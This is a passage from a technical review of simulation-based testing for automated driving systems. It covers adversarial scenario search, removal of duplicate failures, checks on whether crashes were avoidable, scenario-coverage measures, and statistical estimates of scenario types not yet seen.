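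The design of a search can matter more than whether testers use a search or random sampling. *SimFusion* (2026) combines a simple simulator that takes little compute with a detailed one, using a classifier trained on scenarios that ran in both. In two tests of Autoware, another open-source driving system, this method covered 94% and 100% of the known failures. A search using only the detailed simulator covered 60% and 83%, and one using only the simple simulator covered 23% and 0%.

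Researchers can also plant faults in the software, so that they know which faults a method missed. *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (2019) did this with seven faults. It compared random test worlds with worlds generated to include as many different situations as possible. On average, a random world exposed 4.50 of the faults and a varied world exposed 5.05, a difference too small to matter in practice. Random testing was worst at exposing two faults that probably appear only during overtaking.

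None of these experiments compares adversarial search with a team of engineers given the same simulator and number of runs, which would test the sceptic's claim directly. Random sampling is a poor substitute for engineers, who would avoid scenarios in which the cars never meet. A survey cited in *On-Demand Scenario Generation for Testing Automated Driving Systems* (2025) found that engineers also commonly build tests from recorded driving and accident reports. According to the same paper, crash counts from random testing can mislead because randomly generated scenarios differ in how natural they are.

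### Many crashes, few failures

Removing duplicates can greatly shorten a list of failures. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier analysis of DoppelTest, a method that fills the road with several vehicles all running the software under test. DoppelTest generated 330 scenarios, 52 of which ended in accidents. Only 4 of those 52 were distinct; the other 48 repeated them with changes to objects that should not have affected the vehicle's decisions. For each system it tested, *Dynasto* likewise reduced about 200 failures to about 12 patterns. In the Apollo experiment by Chen and colleagues, AV-Fuzzer averaged about 60 crashes per type, and their own search averaged 28.

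The number of duplicate failures removed depends on what counts as the same failure. *scenoRITA* (2021) groups violations by their recorded features and keeps one from each group. This removed 25% of the violations found by its full version and about a third of those found by two simpler versions. *Dance of the ADS* (2024) groups collisions partly by the paths of the two road users involved. People then review the groups, because automatic clusters vary in how useful and coherent they are. *Clustering-based Criticality Analysis for Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (Schütt, Otten and Sax, 2023) clusters all the concrete scenarios from one template to select a smaller set that represents the rest.

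Clustering groups the failures a search has found but doesn't widen the search. It can also merge failures that have different causes, because the software may respond differently to scenarios that look identical to an engineer. In a test by Li and colleagues, LMDrive, a driving system built on a language model, successfully merged at a junction ahead of a car 35 metres away. When they added a second car 10 metres behind the first, LMDrive waited for both to pass, although the extra car should have made no difference.

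Some of the failures that adversarial search finds most often are obvious ones. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) reports 1,000 runs of DriveFuzz, a tool that finds failures by repeatedly mutating scenarios. Of the 169 runs that failed, 150 involved running a red light, 23 a collision and 10 a vehicle that got stuck. Any engineer would test red lights early on, so people would have found this failure without adversarial search.

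### Crashes that are not the vehicle's fault

A search that scores scenarios only by how close they come to a crash does not favor crashes that the ego vehicle caused. Li and colleagues collected counts from earlier analyses.

| Source of the scenarios | Crashes | Not the ego vehicle's fault |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting positions, other cars at constant speed | 1,109 | 1,109 (100%) |
| AV-Fuzzer | 192 | 151 (79%) |
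| DriveFuzz | 31 | 10 (32%) |
| CARLA Leaderboard, a public benchmark | 104 | 25 (24%) |

A random method produced the worst figure, so adversarial search did not create this problem. Cars that never change speed will hit anything in their path. Raw crash counts are therefore unreliable for both methods when comparing search with random sampling.

Researchers have been slow to check whether the failures found by adversarial search were avoidable. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) found that most of the studies it reviewed did not consider whether the vehicle could have avoided the failure. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reported that existing generators still mix avoidable crashes with crashes that no reasonable driving could have prevented. Its method takes responsibility into account when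 choosing the adversary, generating the adversary's path and judging the outcome.

Filters can act before or after the search. *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (2021) discards unpromising scenes beforehand. For example, it requires the ego vehicle to move faster than 1 m/s at some point, because a stationary car cannot avoid a collision. *Automated and Complete Generation of Traffic Scenarios at Road Junctions* (2024) filters afterwards, counting a collision as avoidable if both the camera and the laser scanner detected the other road user in at least 90% of the last 60 frames. This rule does not check whether the vehicle had room to stop.

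*Teach-to-Crash* (2026) checks the room instead. It looks at the two seconds before the crash and calls the crash avoidable if, at any moment, the vehicle had at least 5 metres of free space to the side or a clear distance ahead greater than

$$d_{\text{stop}} = \frac{v^2}{2a} + 1.5 \text{ m},$$

where $v$ is the vehicle's speed and $a$ is an assumed maximum braking of 6.5 m/s². The paper itself treats the result as weak evidence that a scenario exposes a correctable fault.

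The crash from the hand-worked cut-in search shows how such a rule can go wrong. The ego vehicle hit car A 4.4 seconds after A began to brake, and would have avoided the crash if it had reacted within 0.3 seconds instead of 0.4. But the rule covers only the last two seconds before impact. At the start of that window, the ego vehicle was moving at 18 m/s, about 14 metres behind A. The formula requires 26 metres, and the gap stayed too short until impact. Unless there was room to swerve, the rule labels the crash unavoidable, and the tester loses a real finding about reaction time.

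A crash may be avoidable even when the ego vehicle is not at fault. If another driver runs a stop sign, that driver is to blame, but the ego vehicle might still be able to brake in time. Li and colleagues would not count such a crash against the ego vehicle, since they assume that other road users obey the rules. This is fair to the software, but real drivers do run stop signs, and a developer who filters out every such crash learns nothing about how the vehicle responds to them.

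### What a person can work out by hand

Li and colleagues judge a test method by its effectiveness and its validity. An effective method finds defects quickly, cheaply and comprehensively. A valid method produces results that match the vehicle's real abilities, so it avoids both false rejection, which is failing a vehicle in a situation it could not have handled, and false acceptance, which is passing a vehicle that was merely lucky. For instance, suppose the ego vehicle and another car approach a merge at the same speed, and they can crash only within 5 metres of the meeting point. If their distances to that point differ by more than 10 metres, the ego vehicle will pass even if it ignores the other car.

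To avoid both errors, they calculate the hardest test that a vehicle can still pass. The ego vehicle has to cross or join a road where another car has priority, and a stationary car blocks the lane beyond. Let $x_e$ be the ego vehicle's distance from the conflict point and $v_e$ its speed. The approaching car drives at the speed limit $v_l$. The shortest distances from the conflict point at which the ego vehicle can still go first are

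$$\hat{x}_a = T(x_e, v_e)\, v_l, \qquad \hat{x}_f = B\big(V(x_e, v_e)\big)$$

for the approaching car and the stationary car respectively. $T$ is the time the ego vehicle needs to reach the conflict point, $V$ is its speed on arrival, and $B$ is its braking distance from that speed.

For example, suppose the ego vehicle is stopped 10 metres before the conflict point and can accelerate at 2 m/s². It reaches the conflict point after 3.2 seconds, travelling at 6.3 m/s. If the other car is travelling at 50 km/h, it must start at least 44 metres from the conflict point. If the ego vehicle can brake at 6 m/s², the stationary car must be at least 3.3 metres past the conflict point. These distances ignore the lengths of the cars. If either distance is shorter, the only safe choice is to wait.

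Li and colleagues ran tests of this kind, with one conflict and two other cars, on eight open driving systems and found failures in all of them. At junctions with yield signs, seven of the eight set off without enough time to cross in between 47.5% and 71.5% of the test cases. The cases were designed to be close to the limit, so these percentages do not describe ordinary driving. Still, people found these failures in some of the most familiar situations on the road, using tests they constructed with a few lines of algebra. This is the best evidence for the sceptic's view, at least for open research software, though commercial developers may have fixed such weaknesses long ago.

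### Searching for variety

A tester can reward the search for finding something new instead of filtering out duplicates afterwards. Corso and colleagues did this in adaptive stress testing. A novelty score rewards distance from the failures or scenarios already recorded, so another copy of a known crash earns little. Sorokin and colleagues tried this in their parking experiment and in another on recognising handwritten digits. They also replaced the weakest scenarios in each generation with random ones. Together, the two changes narrowed the gap to random sampling by 52.1% on average, but the search still did not outperform it.

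*An Interaction-aware Evaluation Method for Highly Automated Vehicles* (2021) discourages repeats in another way. It draws a ball around each failing scenario $s_i$ in the space of parameters, and measures the volume that the balls cover together:

$$\text{FMC} = \operatorname{Vol}\Big(\bigcup_{i:\,P(s_i) < \lambda} B(s_i, r)\Big).$$

$P$ is the vehicle's performance score, $\lambda$ is the threshold below which it fails, and $r$ is the radius of each ball. A second failure at almost the same point adds almost nothing to the total, while one in a separate region adds a whole ball. Maximising this measure therefore favours searching elsewhere once a region has been mapped. The tester has to choose the radius. If it is too small, near copies count as new failures, and if it is too large, one ball can cover two different failures.

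More varied mutations also help for a while. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, MOSAT found new collision types quickly until it had found the common ones, then levelled off. AV-Fuzzer also levelled off, but the two-stage search kept finding new types after both had stopped.

All of these methods measure novelty only along the parameters in the template, so a scenario with the low trailer from the first section can never count as novel. The map also limits what a search can find. Li and colleagues note that the ten maps built into CARLA contain only two roundabouts, and a search on a map without a roundabout will never test one. Pretschner, Hauer and Schmidt (2021), in *Tests für automatisierte und autonome Fahrsysteme*, observe that experts usually define the scenario types and that there are no obvious criteria for when their list is complete. Language models can suggest events that the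 engineers left out, but ScenGE, for example, still relies on a library that people compiled.

### What search does better

Obvious failures can still be important, because engineers think of red lights and short gaps for the same reason that a vehicle failing there would fail often: drivers meet them all the time. Zhao and colleagues work out when it is better to test every scenario type equally and when it is better to sample ordinary driving. If 1,000 tests are spread evenly over 50 types, a type that is prone to failure gets 20 of them. If that type makes up 10% of real driving, 1,000 samples of ordinary driving would include it about 100 times and would be better at exposing the fault. If it makes up only 0.1%, they would include it about once. Chosen tests are therefore most useful for rare situations, and the common failures in a search report are mainly a reminder to repair them before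 searching further.

Algorithms also have an advantage when the software changes. *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a vehicle that moves into a gap between two cars and ends up too close to the one in front. The developer fixes this by making the software keep a larger distance. In the same scenario, the new version stays in its lane. It passes, but the test no longer involves a lane change, so it cannot show how close the new version would get in a gap it does enter. Pretschner and colleagues conclude that a reused test is generally no better than a random one once the behaviour it was meant to test has changed. A scenario template can still be used after the fix, and a search can find new values for it overnight, whereas an engineer with a handwritten list would have to work out the difficult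 cases again for every release.

Search is also more precise. Most people would test a gap of 20 or 25 metres, but the boundary between safe and unsafe seldom falls on a round number. In the cut-in example with car A braking at 7.5 m/s², the vehicle crashed at 24 metres and would have been safe at 40. An algorithm that repeatedly halves this interval can locate the boundary, at 27 metres, to within about 6 centimetres in eight more runs. An engineer could do the same for one parameter, but hardly for a boundary that depends on five. *Guiding the Search Towards Failure-Inducing Test Inputs Using Support Vector Machines* (2024) fits a statistical model of the failing region as the search proceeds, then draws new scenarios from inside that region. The precision is useful because failures cluster near such boundaries. The most common kind that Li and colleagues found occurs where a driving system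 switches from waiting to going.

Halving the interval works only if every gap above the boundary is safe, and that assumption often fails. Five of the eight driving systems passed a hard test and then failed an easier one, in which the other cars were further away. In the scenario types where this happened, it affected 1.7% to 7.3% of test cases. Apollo also braked inconsistently, needing 26 metres more to stop from 27.5 m/s when it started at that speed than when it had already slowed down from 30 m/s.

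People are most likely to miss failures in the easier versions of a scenario when the vehicle passes the hardest version, since engineers then have little reason to test the others. A search that scores only danger is also likely to miss these failures, because it moves towards the hard cases and stays there. Li and colleagues found them by continuing to test after the vehicle had passed the hardest case, making the scenario easier in regular steps.

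## Measuring how much of the scenario space has been tested

Testing a scenario in regular steps, from hard to easy, is a small version of a broader strategy: spreading tests over the whole template and tracking which parts remain untested. Ideally a developer would test every combination of values, but the number of combinations grows too fast as parameters are added. A template with ten parameters and ten values for each contains $10^{10}$ concrete scenarios, which would take about 116 days to run at 1,000 simulations a second. With twenty parameters there are $10^{20}$, which would take about three billion years at the same rate. Even that rate is a generous assumption, since for ten-second scenarios it is equivalent to 10,000 simulators running in real time.

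Coverage measures replace the full set of possible scenarios with a list short enough for a tester to finish, such as bins, pairs of values or traffic patterns. The same tests can have high coverage on one list and low coverage on another.

### How many tests would be enough

One way to set a target is to convert the driving distance that a statistical proof of safety would require into a number of scenarios. Amersbach and Winner (2019) did this in *Defining Required and Feasible Test Coverage for Scenario-Based Validation* and estimated that the required number was about ten times what a developer could feasibly simulate. This gap is much smaller than the figures above suggest because even a very long drive contains only a sample of the possible combinations. The estimate depends on assumptions, and Amersbach and Winner warned that developers still lacked representative catalogues of scenarios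 and good enough sensor models.

In separate work, the same two researchers calculated how many fewer scenarios a developer would need if they tested each driving function separately. The position of the sun can blind a camera, for instance, but doesn't directly affect how the planner chooses a path, so the planner's tests can leave it out. The researchers did the calculation for nine motorway scenarios. Nobody knew how many conditions have to coincide before an automated vehicle fails, so they tried a range from three to ten. If the tests have to include every combination of three values, the number of scenarios falls by a factor of about 130, from 6.8 million to 50,000. If they have to include every combination of ten, it falls by a factor of about 20, from $6.7 \times 10^{14}$ to $3.1 \times 10^{13}$, which is still far too many to run.

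The researchers assumed the parameters and their step sizes. They also assumed that a single function fails under simpler combinations of conditions than the whole vehicle does, which accounts for part of the saving. Separate tests of each function may not replace a test of the whole system. In the cut-in at 15 metres, the ego vehicle has to start braking within 0.5 seconds of car A. Perception and planning could each pass a test that allows 0.4 seconds, but together take up to 0.8 seconds and cause a crash.

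### Bins and combinations

The simplest measure divides the range of each parameter into bins and counts the bins that contain at least one test. *WM-Cov* (2026), a proposal for simulators built on learned world models, defines it for a set of tests $\mathcal{T}$ and a dimension $d$ as

$$\mathrm{Cov}_d(\mathcal{T}) = \frac{\text{bins of } d \text{ that contain at least one test}}{\text{all bins of } d \text{ that count}}.$$

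Two parameters of the cut-in are the gap, divided into 11 bins of 5 metres, and car A's braking, divided into 4 bins of 2 m/s². A tester can fill every bin of both parameters with 11 runs, but those runs cover at most 11 of the 44 possible pairs of a gap bin and a braking bin, or 25%. The runs might never combine a short gap with hard braking.

*WM-Cov* combines the two scores in a weighted average. The 11 runs score 62.5% if both scores count equally, and 92.5% if the single bins count for 90% of the total. The dimensions in *WM-Cov* describe what happened in the run as well as what the tester specified. They include the interaction between road users, the kind of failure and whether the run is valid as evidence. Counting inputs alone would give credit for a specified cut-in even if the two cars never came near each other.

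Combinatorial testing extends the count from pairs to combinations of any size $t$. For $n$ parameters with $v$ values each, the coverage is

$$\mathrm{Cov}_t(\mathcal{T}) = \frac{\text{distinct } t\text{-value combinations in the tests}}{\binom{n}{t} v^t}.$$

The cut-in has five parameters. If each has ten values, there are 100,000 possible scenarios but only 1,000 pairs of values. Each run covers ten pairs, so covering all of them takes at least 100 runs, and usually somewhat more because some pairs repeat. The minimum is still 100 with twenty parameters, which is why the method is appealing. Covering all triples takes at least 1,000 runs.

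Testing every pair of parameter values works if failures depend on few conditions at once. Suppose the ego vehicle fails only at one particular combination of gap, braking value and speed. These three parameters form 1,000 combinations, and 100 runs cover at most 100 of them, so a 100-run list that includes every pair has about a one-in-ten chance of including the failure.

### Situations, scenes and recordings

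Testers can also count recognisable traffic situations. *Assessing behaviour coverage in a multi-agent system simulation for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) describes situation coverage, which covers circumstances outside and inside the vehicle, and requirements coverage, which checks the vehicle against defined acceptability criteria. Tahir and Alexander (2021), in *Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, define a situation as the starting configuration of a run. They built a set of situations for two cars meeting at a T-junction in the CARLA simulator. The set includes 12 ways for the cars' paths to cross and eight environmental factors, such as fog and road friction, each divided into six bins. Their generator counts how often it has used each bin and favours the least used.

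The counts are separate for each factor. A hundred runs are enough to use each of the 12 crossings about eight times and each weather bin about 17 times, so coverage by these counts is nearly complete. But the factors combine into about 20 million situations, and 100 runs can include at most 0.0005% of them.

Neither bins nor lists of this kind cope well with a changing number of road users. Mühlenstädt and Bause (2026), in *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving*, turn each moment of traffic into a graph instead. Every road user is a node, and an edge records whether another one is ahead, behind, in a neighbouring lane or coming the other way. They wrote down 18 patterns with two to five road users, such as a cut-in or a row of vehicles at a junction, and an algorithm looks for each pattern inside the larger graphs. The frequency of a pattern $A$ in a set of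 scenes $\mathcal{G}$ is then

$$p_{\mathcal{G}}(A) = \frac{|\{G \in \mathcal{G} : G \text{ contains } A\}|}{|\mathcal{G}|}.$$

One study compared 2,050 simulated scenes from CARLA with 17,000 real ones from Argoverse 2.0, a set of recordings from six American cities. A cut-out at a junction, in which a car ahead leaves the lane, appeared in 8.2% of the real scenes and 0.3% of the simulated ones. Patterns also occurred together more often in real traffic. For example, 15.2% of the real scenes included both following and overtaking, compared with 1.8% of the simulated ones. Some gaps were in the cars' speeds. One common pattern was present in both sets, but the simulated scenes had too few neighbouring cars driving at 12 to 15 m/s.

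A checklist would have missed the first gap, because 0.3% of 2,050 scenes is about six, enough to mark the item as covered. However, comparing against a reference set cannot reveal a pattern missing from both sets, and the 18 patterns accounted for only 62% of the nodes. Mühlenstädt and Bause also generated the simulated traffic with their own script, so the gaps reflect that traffic rather than the limits of CARLA. To go beyond a handwritten list, they trained a neural network that places similar graphs close together, so testers can look for near duplicates and for real scenes without a simulated counterpart.

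Another approach counts only what could physically affect the vehicle. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) describes PhysCov, which combines the vehicle's dynamics with its sensor inputs to estimate the region of influence during a test drive. A car at 108 km/h that can brake at 6 m/s² needs 75 metres to stop, so an obstacle 60 metres ahead limits what it can do, but one 200 metres ahead does not yet. On a measure of reachable space, two scenes that differ only in the distant obstacle would count as one. Coverage is the number of distinct shapes of reachable space in the tests, divided by the number possible.

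SCOUT is a fast way to label recordings. The team, from Stanford University and the American self-driving company Nuro, started from a list of conflicts drawn up for a large study of human drivers and used 68 types, such as a car turning across another's path. Coverage here is the share of those types that appear in the recordings. Measuring it requires a label for every scene, and a person needs 10 to 15 minutes to label one.

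Yildiz and colleagues first used 8,000 labelled scenes to train a large model that interprets images, then had it label 80,000 more scenes. They then trained a much smaller model, SCOUT, to reproduce those labels from data that the vehicle's perception software had already computed. On 2,000 test scenes, the large model reached an F1 score of 0.84 and SCOUT reached 0.80. The F1 score combines the share of flagged conflicts that are real with the share of real conflicts that are flagged, and a perfect labeller scores 1. SCOUT took 7.3 seconds per scene, compared with 69.4 seconds for the large model.

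The reference labels came mostly from an automated tool designed by experts, and the team treated them as human labels, so the scores measure agreement with that tool. Errors also matter more for coverage than an average score suggests, because a single false report can mark a rare type as covered. If a model wrongly reports a certain conflict in one scene out of 1,000, it will report that conflict about 90 times in a collection of 90,000 scenes, even if it never happened. A list based on human drivers' conflicts may also omit those that only automated drivers have. Determining whether the list of types is complete is a separate statistical problem.

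### Maps of the tested area

Instance-space analysis plots tests as points on a two-dimensional map and measures how much of the map they fill. In *Identifying and Explaining Safety-critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles via Key Features*, Neelofar and Aleti (2022) applied it to 28,946 scenarios for Apollo 5.0. They began with 61 features of each scenario, including the speed of the nearest obstacle and the colour of the traffic light. An algorithm selected the ten features that best separated failures from passes, then projected them onto two dimensions so that scenarios with similar features stay close together and failures cluster on one side.

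The map needs an outer border to show what is missing. Neelofar and Aleti took the highest and lowest value of each feature and formed all 1,024 combinations of these extremes. They removed the combinations that are unlikely to occur, such as a high value of one feature with a low value of another when the two normally rise together. The border is the outline of the rest, and coverage is a ratio of areas:

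$$\mathrm{Coverage} = \frac{\text{area that the tests fill}}{\text{area inside the border}} = \frac{29.84}{91.28} = 32.69\%.$$

A second set of tests checks whether a car stays in its lane on winding roads. For these tests, the algorithm kept three of 15 features, and the coverage was 50.01%.

A classifier predicted the outcomes of unseen tests better with the ten selected Apollo features (F1 score of 0.87) than with randomly chosen features (0.78). The border is less well justified because it comes from the extremes of the same test suite. If no test went above 60 km/h, the border would stop at 60 km/h, and leaving higher speeds untested would not lower the score. Flattening ten dimensions into two also puts very different scenarios on the same spot, so a filled area can still contain untested combinations. An empty area can be hard to fill because one of the ten features is how hard the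 ego vehicle brakes, which depends partly on the software under test.

### Safe, unsafe and unknown regions

A developer wants to know where the vehicle fails, and a count of bins answers that only if every scenario in a bin has the same outcome as the one tested. Tu, Suo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Scalable Coverage-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, dispense with bins. Their method, GUARD, fits a Gaussian process to the test scores, as Bayesian optimisation does, and uses it to predict the outcome of every untested scenario in the template. If the predicted score of scenario $x$ is $\mu(x)$, the uncertainty is $\sigma(x)$ and the vehicle needs a score of at least $c$ to pass, then

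$$\Pr(\text{pass}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(x) - c}{\sigma(x)}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. GUARD classifies $x$ as safe if this probability is at least $\alpha$, as unsafe if the probability of failing is at least $\alpha$, and as unknown otherwise. Coverage is the share of the template that it classifies as either safe or unsafe.

Suppose the rule is a minimum distance of 1 metre and $\alpha$ is 0.7. A scenario with a predicted distance of 2 metres and an uncertainty of 1 metre has an 84% chance of passing and counts as safe. With an uncertainty of 3 metres, the chance is 63%, and the scenario stays unknown until there are enough nearby tests to classify it.

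To choose the next test, GUARD looks for the scenario with the highest value of

$$h(x) = \beta\,\sigma(x) - |\mu(x) - c|,$$

where the constant $\beta$ was 0.5 in the experiments. The first term favours scenarios about which little is known, and the second favours those near the border between passing and failing. An adversarial search would spend more of its runs on the worst crashes, which give less information about where the border lies.

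Tu and colleagues tested a motion planner on ten logical scenarios, mostly cut-ins, merges and lane changes, each with five parameters. Every method had 1,000 runs per scenario. To get the true outcomes, they ran a fine grid of parameter values for each scenario beforehand, interpolated between the grid points and checked the predictions at 20,000 random points.

| Method | Template classified (coverage) | Failing region correctly classified as unsafe | "Safe" region that in fact fails |
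|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 87.7% | 25.0% | 18.9% |
| All pairs | 92.2% | 24.3% | 18.2% |
| All triples | 92.4% | 22.5% | 20.9% |
| GUARD | 94.3% | 58.9% | 5.9% |

The list of pairs covered 92.2% of the template but recognised only a quarter of the failing region. Its coverage figure measures how much of the template the method classified, whether correctly or not. The methods based on bins did well on templates with one or two parameters, where the bins can be narrow, and much worse with five. GUARD was clearly better but missed about 40% of the failing region. When the team replaced GUARD's selection rule with three rules that look for the worst scenario, it missed roughly half.

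The reference comes from a fine grid, so it too would miss any failure region narrower than the grid's spacing. GUARD also assumes that the score changes smoothly between neighbouring scenarios, and Tu and colleagues did not include categorical parameters, such as vehicle type. Within those limits, the map is useful for comparing software versions. When Tu and colleagues made the planner more aggressive, the region that GUARD classified as unsafe grew from 18.5% to 24.0% of the templates. The two maps also showed which scenarios only the new version failed.

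### How full coverage can mislead

Suppose a tester runs one randomly placed scenario in every bin and reports 100% coverage. If a failure region fills 1% of one bin, the test has a 99% chance of missing it. For a 95% chance of hitting the region, the tester needs about 300 runs in that bin, by the same calculation as for failure-free miles. Because the tester doesn't know in advance which bin contains the region, a template with 100,000 bins would need about 30 million runs. The coverage score would already reach 100% after the first 100,000 runs, one in each bin.

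The position of the bin edges also changes the score. Consider five cut-ins with gaps of 15, 17, 28, 39 and 51 metres. If the tester divides the range from 5 to 60 metres into five equal bins, with edges at 16, 27, 38 and 49 metres, each bin contains one test and the coverage is 100%. If the edges are at 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 metres instead, the first two tests share a bin, two of the six bins are empty and the coverage is 67%. Wider bins also raise the score, and with a single bin, one test gives 100% coverage. GUARD has no bins, but its threshold $\alpha$ has a similar effect. When $\alpha$ is 0.5, every scenario counts as either safe or unsafe, and the coverage is 100% before the first simulation.

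Coverage only accounts for factors that someone has made into parameters. The low trailer behind car A from the first section cannot reduce the coverage of the cut-in template, because the template has no parameter for it. Adding a missing factor can greatly reduce the score. If a tester has run all 100,000 combinations of five parameters and then adds road wetness with ten values, the same runs cover 10% of the new template. A developer who looks harder for missing factors can therefore report lower coverage than one who does not.

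Most of these measures also weight every bin equally, whether drivers encounter it daily or once in a lifetime. Li and colleagues similarly criticize the CARLA Leaderboard for adding up failures from ordinary and critical tests without an explanation of how that mix relates to real driving. Estimating residual risk from coverage requires knowing how often each bin occurs on the road, as well as further assumptions.

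### Coverage and the number of failures found

Coverage would still be a useful guide if test suites with higher coverage reliably exposed more faults. Neelofar and Aleti (2023) tested this most directly in *Towards Reliable AI*. They drew 30 samples of 2,500 scenarios from each of two large test suites and compared several measures with the number of failing scenarios in each sample. Instance-space coverage correlated moderately with failures, but the correlation was not statistically significant. The area of the map that the tests filled correlated very weakly with failures. Shannon's index, which is higher when values are spread more evenly, rose with the number of failures in one suite but fell as failures increased in the other.

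One measure, the area of the map in which failures predominate, did correlate strongly, but the sampling almost guarantees this result. Neelofar and Aleti deliberately varied the share of failing scenarios from 5% to 75%, so one sample had 125 failures to place on the map and another had 1,875. More failures will normally fill a larger area. A tester has to find the failures before measuring that area, so the measure cannot show what testing has missed. The study also counted failing scenarios, many of which may share a cause.

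Experiments with planted faults come closer to counting distinct failures. Tahir and Alexander planted three faults, one at a time, in the camera-based braking of their ego vehicle. One fault made the vehicle ignore any car it detected with less than 95% confidence. They ran 100 simulations for each fault and counted the crashes beyond the 30 that occurred without a planted fault.

| Planted fault | Extra crashes, situation coverage | Extra crashes, random |
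|---|---|---|
| Brakes only if very sure it sees a car | 28 | 39 |
| Brakes only for a car in the centre of the image | 21 | 24 |
| Brakes only at very short distances | 7 | 10 |

Both methods exposed all three faults, and random generation caused more crashes each time. Tahir and Alexander argue that coverage still gives more reliable failure rates, because random generation tested some crossings only a few times and produced failure rates of 100% for them. This advantage is real but small at this scale, because with about eight runs per crossing, three crashes are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 9% to 76%. The 2019 experiment with seven planted faults also found little difference between varied and random worlds.

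The evidence for combinations is somewhat better. In the emergency braking study by Klück and colleagues, only the systematic lists produced one of the crash types. In Tu and colleagues' experiment, though, triples did no better than pairs. Neither study shows how much coverage is needed. Some researchers measure the coverage of failures instead of scenarios. *SimFusion*, for example, found 88% of the known failures of the motion planner FrenetiX, more than any method it was compared with. This measure works in an experiment where somebody has already mapped the failures, but a developer doesn't have that map.

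In interviews for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), engineers at several companies reported no established method for deciding when scenario coverage is sufficient. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) argues that meaningful coverage criteria for autonomous vehicles do not exist. It also argues that simulated mileage, which manufacturers often quote, is no substitute because it does not show which situations the vehicle met.

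Hungar, of the German Aerospace Center, is more optimistic in *Scenario Space Exploration with Guaranteed Criticality Coverage*. Hungar accepts that simulation can reach only a tiny fraction of the concrete scenarios, but proposes that testing a selection can be enough if the tester makes assumptions about how the system works inside and how to express danger mathematically. In the cut-in, for example, a tester might assume that changing the gap by 1 metre never changes the final distance between the cars by more than 1 metre. A run that ends with 3 metres to spare then rules out a crash at every gap within 3 metres of the one tested, so a finite number of runs can cover the whole range.

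A guarantee that extends test results to the untested scenarios between them depends on the software behaving smoothly. A difference of a few centimetres can make a planner switch from waiting to going and turn a safe stop into a collision, and some of the systems that Li and colleagues tested failed easier cases after passing harder ones. The guarantee would therefore need separate evidence that the vehicle's behaviour has no such jumps, because tests alone cannot rule them out in the scenarios that were not run.

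## Estimating which scenario types are still unseen

A developer could cover every template in the catalogue and still miss scenario types that have no template. Recorded driving can reveal these types because it contains whatever happened on the road, including events no engineer expected. If 50,000 recorded scenarios all fit the existing types, any single missing type is probably rare. Two results from probability theory give a rough idea of how rare it is, and of how much of the traffic all the missing types could make up together.

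### The coupon collector's problem

Hauer and colleagues split the question of when to stop testing into whether the catalogue contains every scenario type and whether the tests cover each type well enough. They address only the first. They model it as the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many pictures of football players a fan has to buy, each chosen at random, to complete the set. Each player represents a scenario type, and each purchase represents a sample, meaning one recorded scenario of any type.

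The developer first sorts the samples into the known types and uses their frequencies as probabilities. The developer then adds one hypothetical unseen type with probability $p$ and shrinks the other probabilities so that the total is still 1. A computer draws types at random until every type, including the hypothetical one, has come up. It repeats this many times to find the number of draws, $S$, that is enough in a share $\tau$ of the repetitions. If the developer has more than $S$ real samples and none is of a new type, the catalogue counts as complete for types with a probability of at least $p$.

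For a single rare type, nobody needs the simulation. The formula for failure-free miles applies, with a new scenario type in place of a fatal failure. The chance that $n$ independent samples all miss the type, $(1-p)^n$, has to fall to $1-\tau$, so

$$n = \frac{\ln(1-\tau)}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{\ln\!\big(1/(1-\tau)\big)}{p}.$$

The numerator is about 3.0 for 95% confidence and 4.6 for 99%. Hauer and colleagues' simulations gave these sample sizes at 95%:

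| Distribution of known types | $p$ = 0.001 | $p$ = 0.0001 | $p$ = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, 15 types | 2,991 | 29,966 | 332,544 |
| Motorway, 45 types | 3,001 | 30,312 | 333,595 |
| City, 6 types | 3,063 | 29,988 | 299,330 |
| City, 30 types | 46,007 | 47,876 | 299,600 |
| Formula | 2,996 | 29,957 | 299,573 |

Most results are within 3% of the values the formula gives. The two motorway results for the rarest type are 11% too high, for no obvious reason. Known types can't be the cause, since even the rarest of them would turn up hundreds of times in that many draws.

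The city distribution with 30 types is a real exception. Fifteen of its known types have probabilities between 0.0001 and 0.0005, and the simulation keeps drawing until it has found those as well. For $k$ types that all have probability $p$, the formula becomes

$$n \approx \frac{\ln\!\big(1/(1-\tau^{1/k})\big)}{p},$$

which gives about 46,000 samples for five types at 0.0001. But a developer who has these types in the catalogue already has no reason to wait for them again. To detect one unknown type at 0.001, about 3,000 samples are enough in this city too.

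Hauer and colleagues invented three of the four distributions. Only the one for the city with six scenario types is based on traffic data, which the US Department of Transportation collected. The one for the city with 30 types adds invented rare types to those six. The match with the formula therefore confirms the arithmetic but is not evidence about real traffic.

The confidence level applies to each scenario type separately, which is also easy to misread. In one example, the developer has 50,000 samples of the 45 motorway types, more than the 46,561 needed for $p$ = 0.0001 at 99%. Hauer and colleagues conclude that with 99% probability no type this common is missing, but the 99% is the chance that a given type this common would have appeared in the samples. If there were 100 such types to find, the chance that at least one was still missing would be about 50%.

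### The share of traffic still unseen

A developer may care less about any one missing type than about all of them together. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and which is also named after Alan Turing, addresses that total. It is the number of types that appear exactly once, $\phi_1$, divided by the number of samples:

$$\hat{M} = \frac{\phi_1}{n}.$$

If 50 types appear once each in 50,000 samples, an estimated 0.1% of encounters will be of types that are not in the data.

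Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj (2024), in *Just Wing It*, explain why such a simple count works. They remove one sample from the data and treat it as the next encounter on the road. It is new if its type appears nowhere else in the data, meaning that type was seen only once. Repeating this for every sample and averaging the results gives $\phi_1/n$.

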